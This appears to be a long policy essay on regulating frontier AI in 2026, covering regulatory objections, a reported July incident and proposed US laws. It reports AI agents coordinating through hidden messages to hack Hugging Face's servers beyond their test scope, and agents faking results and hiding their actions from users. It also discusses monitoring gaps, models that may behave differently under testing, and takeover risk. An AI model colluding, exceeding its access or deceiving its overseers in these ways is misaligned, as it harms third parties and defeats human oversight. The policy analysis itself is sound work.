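The complaint about lost benefits and the view of AI as a normal technology are also much weaker together. Narayanan and Kapoor expect benefits to arrive over decades because hospitals and factories change slowly and drugs still need trials on people. If so, we would lose little by holding back one new model for six months. If a new model could instead end most disease within a few years, AI would be nothing like electricity, and it would be much harder to feel calm about its dangers.

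### Who gains power from the rules?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, chiefly to keep competitors out. His successors call this regulatory capture. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares, did not license a single new major airline between 1938 and 1978, when Congress deregulated the industry. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress to regulate the most powerful AI tools, and this history makes it reasonable to be suspicious of his request.

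Rules can unintentionally favour large companies. If a compulsory audit costs $5 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue on it, while one with $20 million spends 25%. Legislators can reduce this problem with a compute threshold, which applies the rules only above a set amount of training computation, so that small developers pay nothing.

The risk of regulatory capture is a better reason to design rules carefully than to delay them. Industries capture late rules too, and they have more influence once they are older, richer and have more customers. The Atomic Energy Commission gave way to the companies it regulated partly because Congress had also told it to promote nuclear power. An AI regulator should not also have the job of promoting AI.

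The surveillance that strict rules could require is a better objection to them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that training keeps getting cheaper. A government that wanted to stop everyone from building them would have to watch more and more people, using increasingly harsh measures. Thierer rejects global bans and mass surveillance as unworkable and unwise. This objection is serious against a permanent ban but much weaker against inspecting the five to ten companies at the frontier, whose names and data centres are well known.

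Kapoor and Narayanan expand on the fear of state control in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it responds to harm that has not happened, restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They accept that precaution is sometimes justified, but the more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the reasons they want for it. Because rivals can match the best models within months, Kapoor and Narayanan expect nonproliferation to gain little time and then to require further restrictions on open-weight models, on access to models over the internet, and perhaps on what researchers may publish.

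Their history supports some of this worry. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors and criminally investigated a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress later passed a much narrower law, covering people who knowingly helped somebody commit a crime. The government backed down in both cases, which suggests that ordinary politics can correct an overreaction, though slowly.

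The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026 also showed that the American government does not need a new law to control AI companies. A licensing statute would limit officials as well as companies. It would also be less extraordinary by Kapoor and Narayanan's own test, because Congress would have debated it.

### Objections to every early rule, and objections to some

Taken literally, only two of these arguments oppose all early rules on superintelligence: Kaplan's claim that the danger is fictional, and the demand for proof of harm before imposing any legal duty. Few critics hold either position without exceptions. Broughel would allow more aggressive measures against an existential risk once someone had shown it to be large enough, and Thierer accepts that some uses of AI, such as pervasive facial recognition by police, may need precaution. Jotwell, a site where law professors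 review scholarship, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's case does not extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

The other reasons are objections to particular designs. Ignorance is a reason to avoid detailed rules that officials cannot revise, and the benefits lost through delay are a reason to avoid long or open-ended pauses. People who fear regulatory capture have reason to oppose expensive duties that fall on small companies, and those who fear state power have reason to oppose secret or unlimited discretion. A law could avoid all of these objections by requiring the largest developers to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and admit outside examiners, and by including an expiry date so that legislators had to reconsider it.

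Nearly all of these objections apply to a ban on superintelligence and, to a lesser extent, to a licence that officials can refuse. Supporters of those measures would reply that the milder law is easy to defend because it would not stop a company from building superintelligence. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that tests on weaker systems cannot show whether a stronger one is safe, outside examiners could report every warning accurately and the company could still build the stronger system.

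## Did the AI incidents of 2026 produce binding rules?

If small AI failures come before large ones, as Barak expects, lawmakers have a chance to learn from them before anyone dies. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave them that chance. It helped bring about company pauses, dozens of bills, a presidential accord and a federal task force, but by early December it had not led to any new federal duty on the companies that build frontier models.

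### The July breach and other disclosures

OpenAI had set its agents to work separately, but on 12 May one of them left a note asking the others for a missing file, and agents later began to cooperate through such messages. On 11 July they entered Hugging Face's systems, and over the next few days they ran commands on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July, calling the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026). A week later OpenAI added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services.

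METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*. The damage was small compared with that of the elixir or Bhopal. The breach injured nobody, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. The company locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed other training.

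OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board. Staff opened a security investigation on 5 July, but the people leading it did not realise that agents were cooperating, and testing resumed. OpenAI later worked out that its existing monitoring system, which it had not been running on these tests, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

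METR's team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the accident, to investigate its cause, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The team thought that reading the records by hand would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. They noticed no lies in the model's analysis, but were not confident that they would have caught one.

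Anthropic, too, disclosed that its agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that by the end of September Anthropic had disclosed four cases and Meta had also made a disclosure. Anthropic's agents also sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications during tests between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

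Before July, legislators had a published record of smaller failures. In May, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by faking results or hiding what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models for the study, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

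### Pauses that the companies could end themselves

As soon as OpenAI discovered the breach, it paused its frontier models on research work that could run code or reach the internet. In August it delayed the release of Astra, its next model, after finding that Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

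OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. But OpenAI chose the conditions for restarting and decided for itself that it had met them, and no law would have stopped it from restarting sooner.

Anthropic had pledged to pause training powerful models if their abilities outran its ability to control them, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. In August, days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic still insisted that its safety measures were sound enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

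### Dozens of bills and no vote

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but they had taken it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) explains in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In June, 203 state legislators had already signed a letter opposing that draft's proposed freeze on state AI laws.

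Most of the political activity came in September, about seven weeks after the breach became public. Coxon had resigned, and other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were warning that the technology could end human life. By 14 September members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, demanded a vote on a federal testing programme they had proposed in 2025, writing that the rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about what such systems could do.

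The vote did not happen. The House was about to begin a six-week recess that would last until after the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that it would not act before leaving, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until safeguards had passed, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

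On 12 September, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate the speed of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, but neither promise is legally binding. The industry might need the government's help with the second step, because competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law.

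### The accord and the task force

President Trump first responded on 14 September, writing that the idea of AI taking over the world and "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX". Fifteen days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

The accord calls for four layers of oversight at each company: technical controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. It sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times.

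Blumenthal told a Senate hearing the next day that a company could choose to stop being morally bound, as Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*. He is right that nobody can sue to enforce the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord could still have some indirect effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public about what they do, and its text leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law.

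On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and gave officials 60 days to propose a definition. The government now uses the term for ordinary chatbots too, which could make a ban on superintelligence harder to draft and to explain to voters.

Trump then set up a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its recommendations to him are due by 1 February 2027. Clayton said on 17 October that the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", and that the task force was considering compulsory incident reports. Until such a rule exists, companies can decide which incidents to disclose, as they did in the summer. The Justice Department launched its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched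 something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it is meant to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. The Justice Department's task force imposes no safety duties on developers.

### What voters wanted and what Congress passed

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, Lau and colleagues report. The question combined two worries, and a voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may not have been worried about AI safety. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers tackling global risks, cites polls that measured views on safety more directly. They found that four in five Americans, and almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they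 slow development. He adds that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important issue in the backlash against the Republicans, so few members of Congress owe their seats to it alone.

The election also produced no binding rules, but it changed who can call hearings and demand documents. More than two dozen House members from both parties have since formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess future AI failures quickly and advise Congress on how to respond.

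After the election, Congress passed an energy bill that would affect AI by speeding up approvals for data centres and other projects on federal land. The House approved it 249 to 176 on 1 December, with support from 46 Democrats. The Senate had already passed it, and Trump had signalled that he would sign it, according to KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026).

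By early December, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety. AP reported on 4 December that there was still no clear consensus on which ideas could become law, and that Trump favoured "self-policing". Obernolte hoped to pass his bill from the summer before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill would give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre $100 million a year, ten times its current budget. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, since her party will soon control the House.

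California and New York have binding laws for frontier developers, but both passed them before July. The White House has also opposed some state efforts. In February it told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill on safety plans and incident reports. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

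### Did the warning work?

People who think the incidents are leading to binding rules can point to Trump, who went within five weeks from calling the danger a hoax to having an official who was considering compulsory reports. Five months is also a short time for Congress. The quickest of the four American disasters described earlier took about eight months to produce a law, and eight months from OpenAI's disclosure would be late March 2027. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told AP that she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress.

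But the earlier laws followed deaths, and the president signed each of them. It is also unclear how much of September's activity was due to the breach. Solender dates the new bipartisan efforts to the week after the employees spoke out, and links the older bills' revival to their warnings. Hawley and Blumenthal did cite the rogue agents, so the incident probably made the warnings more believable. Without those warnings, an attack on servers that hurt nobody might not have moved Congress.

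Wiblin believes that the breach and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress but were not enough. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Wiblin guesses that winning them over, or changing Trump's mind, will take another event at least as shocking, such as a breach that interrupts services ordinary people use or something as bad as a pandemic caused by AI.

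He therefore wants people to draft good laws now. He expects that after a severe shock, most legislators will know little about AI, and the public may want to punish the companies whether or not that makes anyone safer. He thinks they will probably rally around a slogan such as "ban superintelligence". Kingdon's account of policy windows supports this advice, since legislators in a crisis use whatever proposal is ready. But a finished draft is of little use while the Speaker and the president oppose it. Hawley and Blumenthal had a bill ready in September, and it did not get a vote.

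The autumn's other technology scandal suggests that it also helps to give agencies legal authority before a crisis. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that Nvidia's chief executive had a close relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, whose former company was already facing allegations of helping China obtain restricted chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad. The department could write that rule in 18 days because Congress had given it power over exports long before. Congress has given no agency similar power to set safety rules for AI developers, so officials alarmed by an AI incident would have to wait for a new law.

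Wiblin would use must-pass bills, such as the annual defence bill, to properly fund the Commerce Department's testing centre. He also sees signs of large majorities for protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents to Congress. He thinks these measures would fall well short of what is needed, because developers would still lack the time to check their models as the models approach human ability.

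Waiting for a worse shock also assumes that one will come and that people will survive it. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that the July incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects extremely rapid progress over the following six months and is not sure there will be another warning shot "before it's too late". If she is right, the modest measures Congress could pass now may be the only ones in force when the danger comes.

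## What can a law require before any harm has happened?

Congress has given no federal agency the power to set safety rules for AI developers, but the European Union and California already have such rules, and New York's take effect in January. These laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing. A legislature could go further at almost any stage of a model's development and use. It could require notice before training, a safety case or a licence, limits on the developer's internal use of the model, an independent audit, approval before release, incident reports, and compliance with emergency orders. It could also ban the model. Each measure would catch a different failure, but a developer could satisfy most of them on paper without becoming much safer.

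### What is already in force

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Article 51 presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model for dangers, reduce them, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, examine the model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

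California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers above it must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois passed a bill, SB 315, shortly before a federal draft appeared in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Illinois laws passed in the spring session usually take effect the following 1 January, unless the text names another date.

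Neither California nor New York can stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. The European Commission can take one off the EU market, but it has no power over models that a company keeps for itself in San Francisco.

### Four proposals in Congress

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Lori Trahan is now rewriting. The July text would leave most technical judgements to licensed private inspectors, and federal officials would intervene directly only when a disaster seemed close.

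The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, also appeared in July. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty of care. They had published no text by mid-September, when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed Reuters' reporting from Senate aides and others. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) was still in committee in early November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

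| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate duty-of-care draft | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for the largest | Systems that took over $100 million of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them | Developers of the most advanced models | Anyone building superintelligence or other advanced AI |
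| Main duty before harm | Publish and follow a safety framework; submit to audits | Keep a working means of shutting the model down | Design products with the goal of preventing catastrophe | Never build superintelligence; get approval for other advanced models |
| Who could stop a model | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Department | The government, though a company could go to court | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
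| If officials do nothing | The model goes ahead | The model goes ahead | The model goes ahead | The model waits |

### Why the laws count computation

A law has to identify dangerous models before anyone knows what they can do. Belfield explains that regulating particular abilities would be more direct, but developers often discover those only after training a model, or even after releasing it. Governments therefore use the amount of training computation as a rough substitute, because a company can estimate it in advance.

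The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is large but within reach of several companies. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and might average 40% of that during training. At that rate, 100,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 29 days. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by the estimate Belfield uses, a fifth of the American threshold and twice the European one.

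Computation becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities as training methods improve. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the computation threshold but never lower it. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but objects to that restriction. If a developer learned to build an equally capable model with a third of the computation, the law might no longer cover that model. King would let officials move the threshold in either direction, and would also have the law cover any model that scored high enough on tests of dangerous abilities.

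Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which passes on much of the ability cheaply. The FRONTIER definition counts the computation used in a model's original training and any later fine-tuning, but it doesn't mention the computation used to train the larger model. The drafters clearly knew about the technique, because an emergency order against one model would automatically cover later models trained largely on its outputs. A threshold in dollars, like the Kill Switch Act's $100 million, would exempt larger and larger models as chips get cheaper, because the same money would buy more computation.

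Revenue tests leave the oddest gap. The FRONTIER Act's main duties fall on "large" developers, which must have had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. "Very large" developers, which face the closest inspection, must have over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. King points out that a research company could spend far more than $10 billion without earning anything, and it would not count as very large.

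The same problem affects the lower tier. Safe Superintelligence, a company co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, announced at its 2024 launch that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. A company that kept to such a plan would have no revenue, so it would not need a safety framework or an audit. It would still have to report serious incidents, and the Commerce Secretary could still stop its work. King proposes letting either revenue or spending trigger the duties, which would close the gap in both tiers.

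### Before training begins

A notice rule requires developers to tell the government when they plan a large training run. Officials then learn about the project before the product launch, when they might otherwise first hear of it, and have time to find people who can test the model. The EU comes closest to having such a rule. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets long in advance, so the notice should often arrive before training ends.

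The FRONTIER Act would register companies instead of training runs. A large developer would file its name, addresses, main owners and three contacts, but no description of its models. It would pay $10,000 for each day that it built or ran a frontier model without filing.

A developer could comply on paper with a stricter notice rule by describing its plans vaguely, or by declaring a run just under the threshold and extending it later. Belfield suggests checking companies' declarations against their hardware. Data centres would report how much customers use their chips. Auditors could also send coded challenges to random chips, and a late reply would suggest that the chip was busy with an undeclared run. The auditors would not learn what the chip was computing.

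A safety case requires more, because the developer has to argue that the run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power stations already write such cases. Belfield's version would cover the abilities and risks the developer expects, its security arrangements and its testing plans. Outside assessors would comment on the case. Later the regulator could refuse permission, as regulators can for rocket launches.

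This would identify a project whose developer could not explain how it would contain the resulting system. Before the July attack, for example, OpenAI would have had to show why agents in a hacking exercise could not reach other companies' systems. An assessor might have asked why OpenAI's monitoring system was not running on those tests.

The weakness is that the developer writes the argument and picks the evidence. It could report that a model failed a test of weapons knowledge without mentioning that the model had no search engine during the test. The assessor has to know enough to ask about such omissions, so the shortage of qualified staff is a problem here too.

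No law now in force in Europe, California or New York requires permission to train a model. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders and Casar would require companies to submit plans before development. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers publish a "frontier AI framework" within a year of the bill becoming law. The framework would identify the levels of risk at which the company would act and explain how it decided whether to use or release each model. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements, but each company would choose its own risk levels.

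### While the model is still inside the company

Rules on internal use would cover accidents like the July attack, which happened during OpenAI's own tests. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, unless a developer and the department agreed on another schedule. California has a similar requirement.

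These rules require reports but do not limit what a developer can do, and a developer could comply by sending a short summary that found no serious risk. The reports are also quarterly, and only 60 days passed between the first message among OpenAI's agents and their attack, so the whole sequence could have happened between two reports. A limit would forbid certain uses until the developer had met a condition. For example, it could require live monitoring whenever agents run on code that could reach the internet. The draft SAFE AI Act comes closer to such a limit because it would require tests before internal deployment.

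A compliance audit checks whether a company is following its own rules, while an adequacy assessment checks whether those rules are good enough. The FRONTIER Act would require every large developer to hire an outside firm each year for a compliance audit. This audit could have caught OpenAI's unmonitored tests if the company's framework had promised to monitor all its agents, but without that promise OpenAI could have passed. The easiest way to comply on paper is therefore to publish a vague framework and follow it.

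Very large developers would also need an adequacy assessment at least every six months from an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by Commerce. The IVO would see unredacted records and could interview staff, and it would send its report to the government and the company at the same time. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would then say whether it considered the fixes adequate. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

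The IVO would judge whether a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer expects a model to bring $500 billion in benefits, and there is a 1% chance that it will cause $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model would pass, which would probably alarm most people. The FDA also weighs benefits against risks when it approves a drug, but it has the results of trials on patients. Here both numbers would be forecasts, and the developer would have the best access to the evidence for them.

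The company would also choose and pay its IVO. Credit rating agencies worked this way before the 2008 financial crisis, and they gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. King expects competition to reward good inspectors, since no developer wants one with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But a developer might also want a lenient one.

The bill has some protection against this. Commerce would have to revoke the licence of an IVO whose approved models turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the IVOs were truly independent. But a licensed IVO would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one reason to be strict.

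These assessments would also start late. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have a year to hire an IVO, counted from the day Commerce licensed the first one with room for clients. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and Commerce licensed an IVO on the day its rules were due, a very large developer might not have to hire one until the end of June 2028. The bill sets no deadline for licensing the first IVO, so an administration that disliked the scheme could delay it indefinitely.

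### At release

Approval before release most closely resembles how the FDA controls new drugs. A developer submits the model for testing and waits for a decision. This would catch dangerous abilities in the finished model that nobody predicted before training. Belfield would let the regulator ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training instead of simply refusing approval.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for the most powerful systems, and developers that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill went to a Senate committee in September 2025.

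Kelsey's struggle to hold back thalidomide showed how much it matters what happens when officials miss a deadline. Stan's account suggests the Senate draft would work more like the drug law of her day, since developers would not need permission to release a model, though the government could block one it judged unsafe. A small, overworked office would find it much easier to withhold approval than to build a case for blocking a release.

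A duty of care also leaves more undecided than an approval does. According to Stan, companies would have to design their products "with the goal of" preventing catastrophic risks. A developer could document that goal thoroughly and still release a dangerous model, and someone would later have to decide whether the design had been careful enough. The senators were still arguing in September about who would run the safety tests.

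The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish a report on each new model, including risk assessment results, by the day of release, but it would not require approval. The developer could delay publication if it released the model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, as long as Commerce got the report.

Developers can get around an approval rule that applies only to release by keeping their best model for internal use. If release requires six months of testing and internal use requires none, a company could use its strongest system for AI research while customers received an older one. Approval can also make a model seem safer than it is if the model detects the tests and behaves differently during them, or if the company adds new tools after approval. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses later changes by requiring a new report after a "substantial modification", which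 includes releasing the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a copy.

### After something goes wrong

Incident reports are meant to warn other companies when one has an accident. The FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to Commerce within 72 hours, and to alert law enforcement within 24 hours if anyone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident covers theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, "loss of control", and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Members of the public could also submit reports.

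OpenAI would have met this deadline in July, when it told the public a day after tracing the breach. An earlier report would have been more useful, but the bill does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI could reasonably have decided that the odd messages its staff saw in May did not count.

The 72 hours would begin only when the developer had learned enough to believe that an incident had happened, so a company that monitored its models poorly would have less to report. Officials would keep the reports confidential, and Congress would receive anonymised totals once a year from January 2028. Keeping the reports confidential would protect trade secrets and may encourage honesty, but other developers would learn little from them unless Commerce passed on the technical details.

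An emergency order is for a danger that somebody discovers after training or release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The power would begin as soon as the bill became law. It would work in two stages:

1. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, and could skip advance notice if there was no time. It would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide, with the burden of showing adequate evidence.
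2. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only by making new findings on the current facts.

Courts could not review the order until the second stage, except on constitutional claims, so a company might have to stop for 45 days before a judge looked at the reasons. A company that broke an order would have to pay up to $10 million a day. The order would have to state what the developer must do to get it lifted, and the government would publish final orders with sensitive parts removed. Anthropic had none of these protections in June, when the Commerce Department restricted its models through export controls.

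The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented the June order. Officials could cite foreign access or another security concern, and a court would have to decide whether that was really a separate reason.

The FRONTIER Act assumes that a developer can obey such an order. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the means to do so, including the ability to cut off users, suspend risky accounts and shut a system down completely. The Homeland Security Department could order anything from slowing a model down to a total shutdown, and companies that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Companies would also have to preserve the model's weights and records of what happened so investigators could study the failure.

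A company could technically comply by demonstrating the shutdown switch on its own servers, where it would probably work. Shutting down OpenAI's servers would have stopped the July agents themselves, but not necessarily any programs they had left running elsewhere. A company also cannot switch off copies of a model that outsiders have already downloaded.

### What the states would lose

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate people who use AI systems, protect children and apply general laws that do not target AI developers. The override is narrower than the one in the preceding draft, the Great American AI Act, which covered all state laws specifically regulating how companies develop AI models. But the earlier override would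 have expired after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), while the one in the FRONTIER Act, the July bill, has no end date.

King describes the override as applying to "new" state laws, which might leave existing ones alone. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of what the clause is aimed at. If Trahan's office is right, developers could owe less for several months than they do under California law today. The override has no delayed start, but Commerce would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports, and companies would have a year to publish their frameworks.

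The case for an override is that companies should not have to write three similar reports for three states or obey rules that contradict each other. In return, the states' attorneys general could receive the federal reports under the bill and sue developers for violations. Congress could keep these advantages and avoid the gap by ending each state duty only when its federal replacement takes effect.

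### Writing a ban on superintelligence

A ban is meant to prevent the failure that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, which no test would reveal in time. The bill from Sanders and Casar would permanently ban superintelligence, with prison terms for some violators. It would also pause advanced AI development until the new department had written rules, and require the supervised destruction of any superintelligence already built. Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

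Sanders and Casar had to define something that does not exist, and their definition changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from early September, described a system with abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that somebody could easily modify to have them. Their announcement of the bill on 23 September, reposted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described an AI that "exceeds" human abilities "across most domains". The newer wording is much narrower, because a system that equals people at many tasks would no longer qualify. Both versions also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity.

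Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a similar list as the definition of superintelligence itself. Its examples are the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when a human tries to shut the system down.

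Officials can test for a list of abilities more easily than for general superiority to humans, but developers can also more easily appear to comply. A developer could train a model to refuse to help with weapons, but the model would still have the knowledge, and somebody could cheaply remove the refusals. The developer could also keep dangerous abilities in separate systems and combine them later. Neither trick would work if officials tested what a model could do without its safeguards and with the tools its users might add.

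The FRONTIER Act's key concept is catastrophic risk, and it does not define superintelligence. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make or release a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. This definition would cover a superintelligence that killed everyone, but a gradual loss of human control over institutions might never produce a single qualifying incident.

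### GPT-6 Astra under two bills

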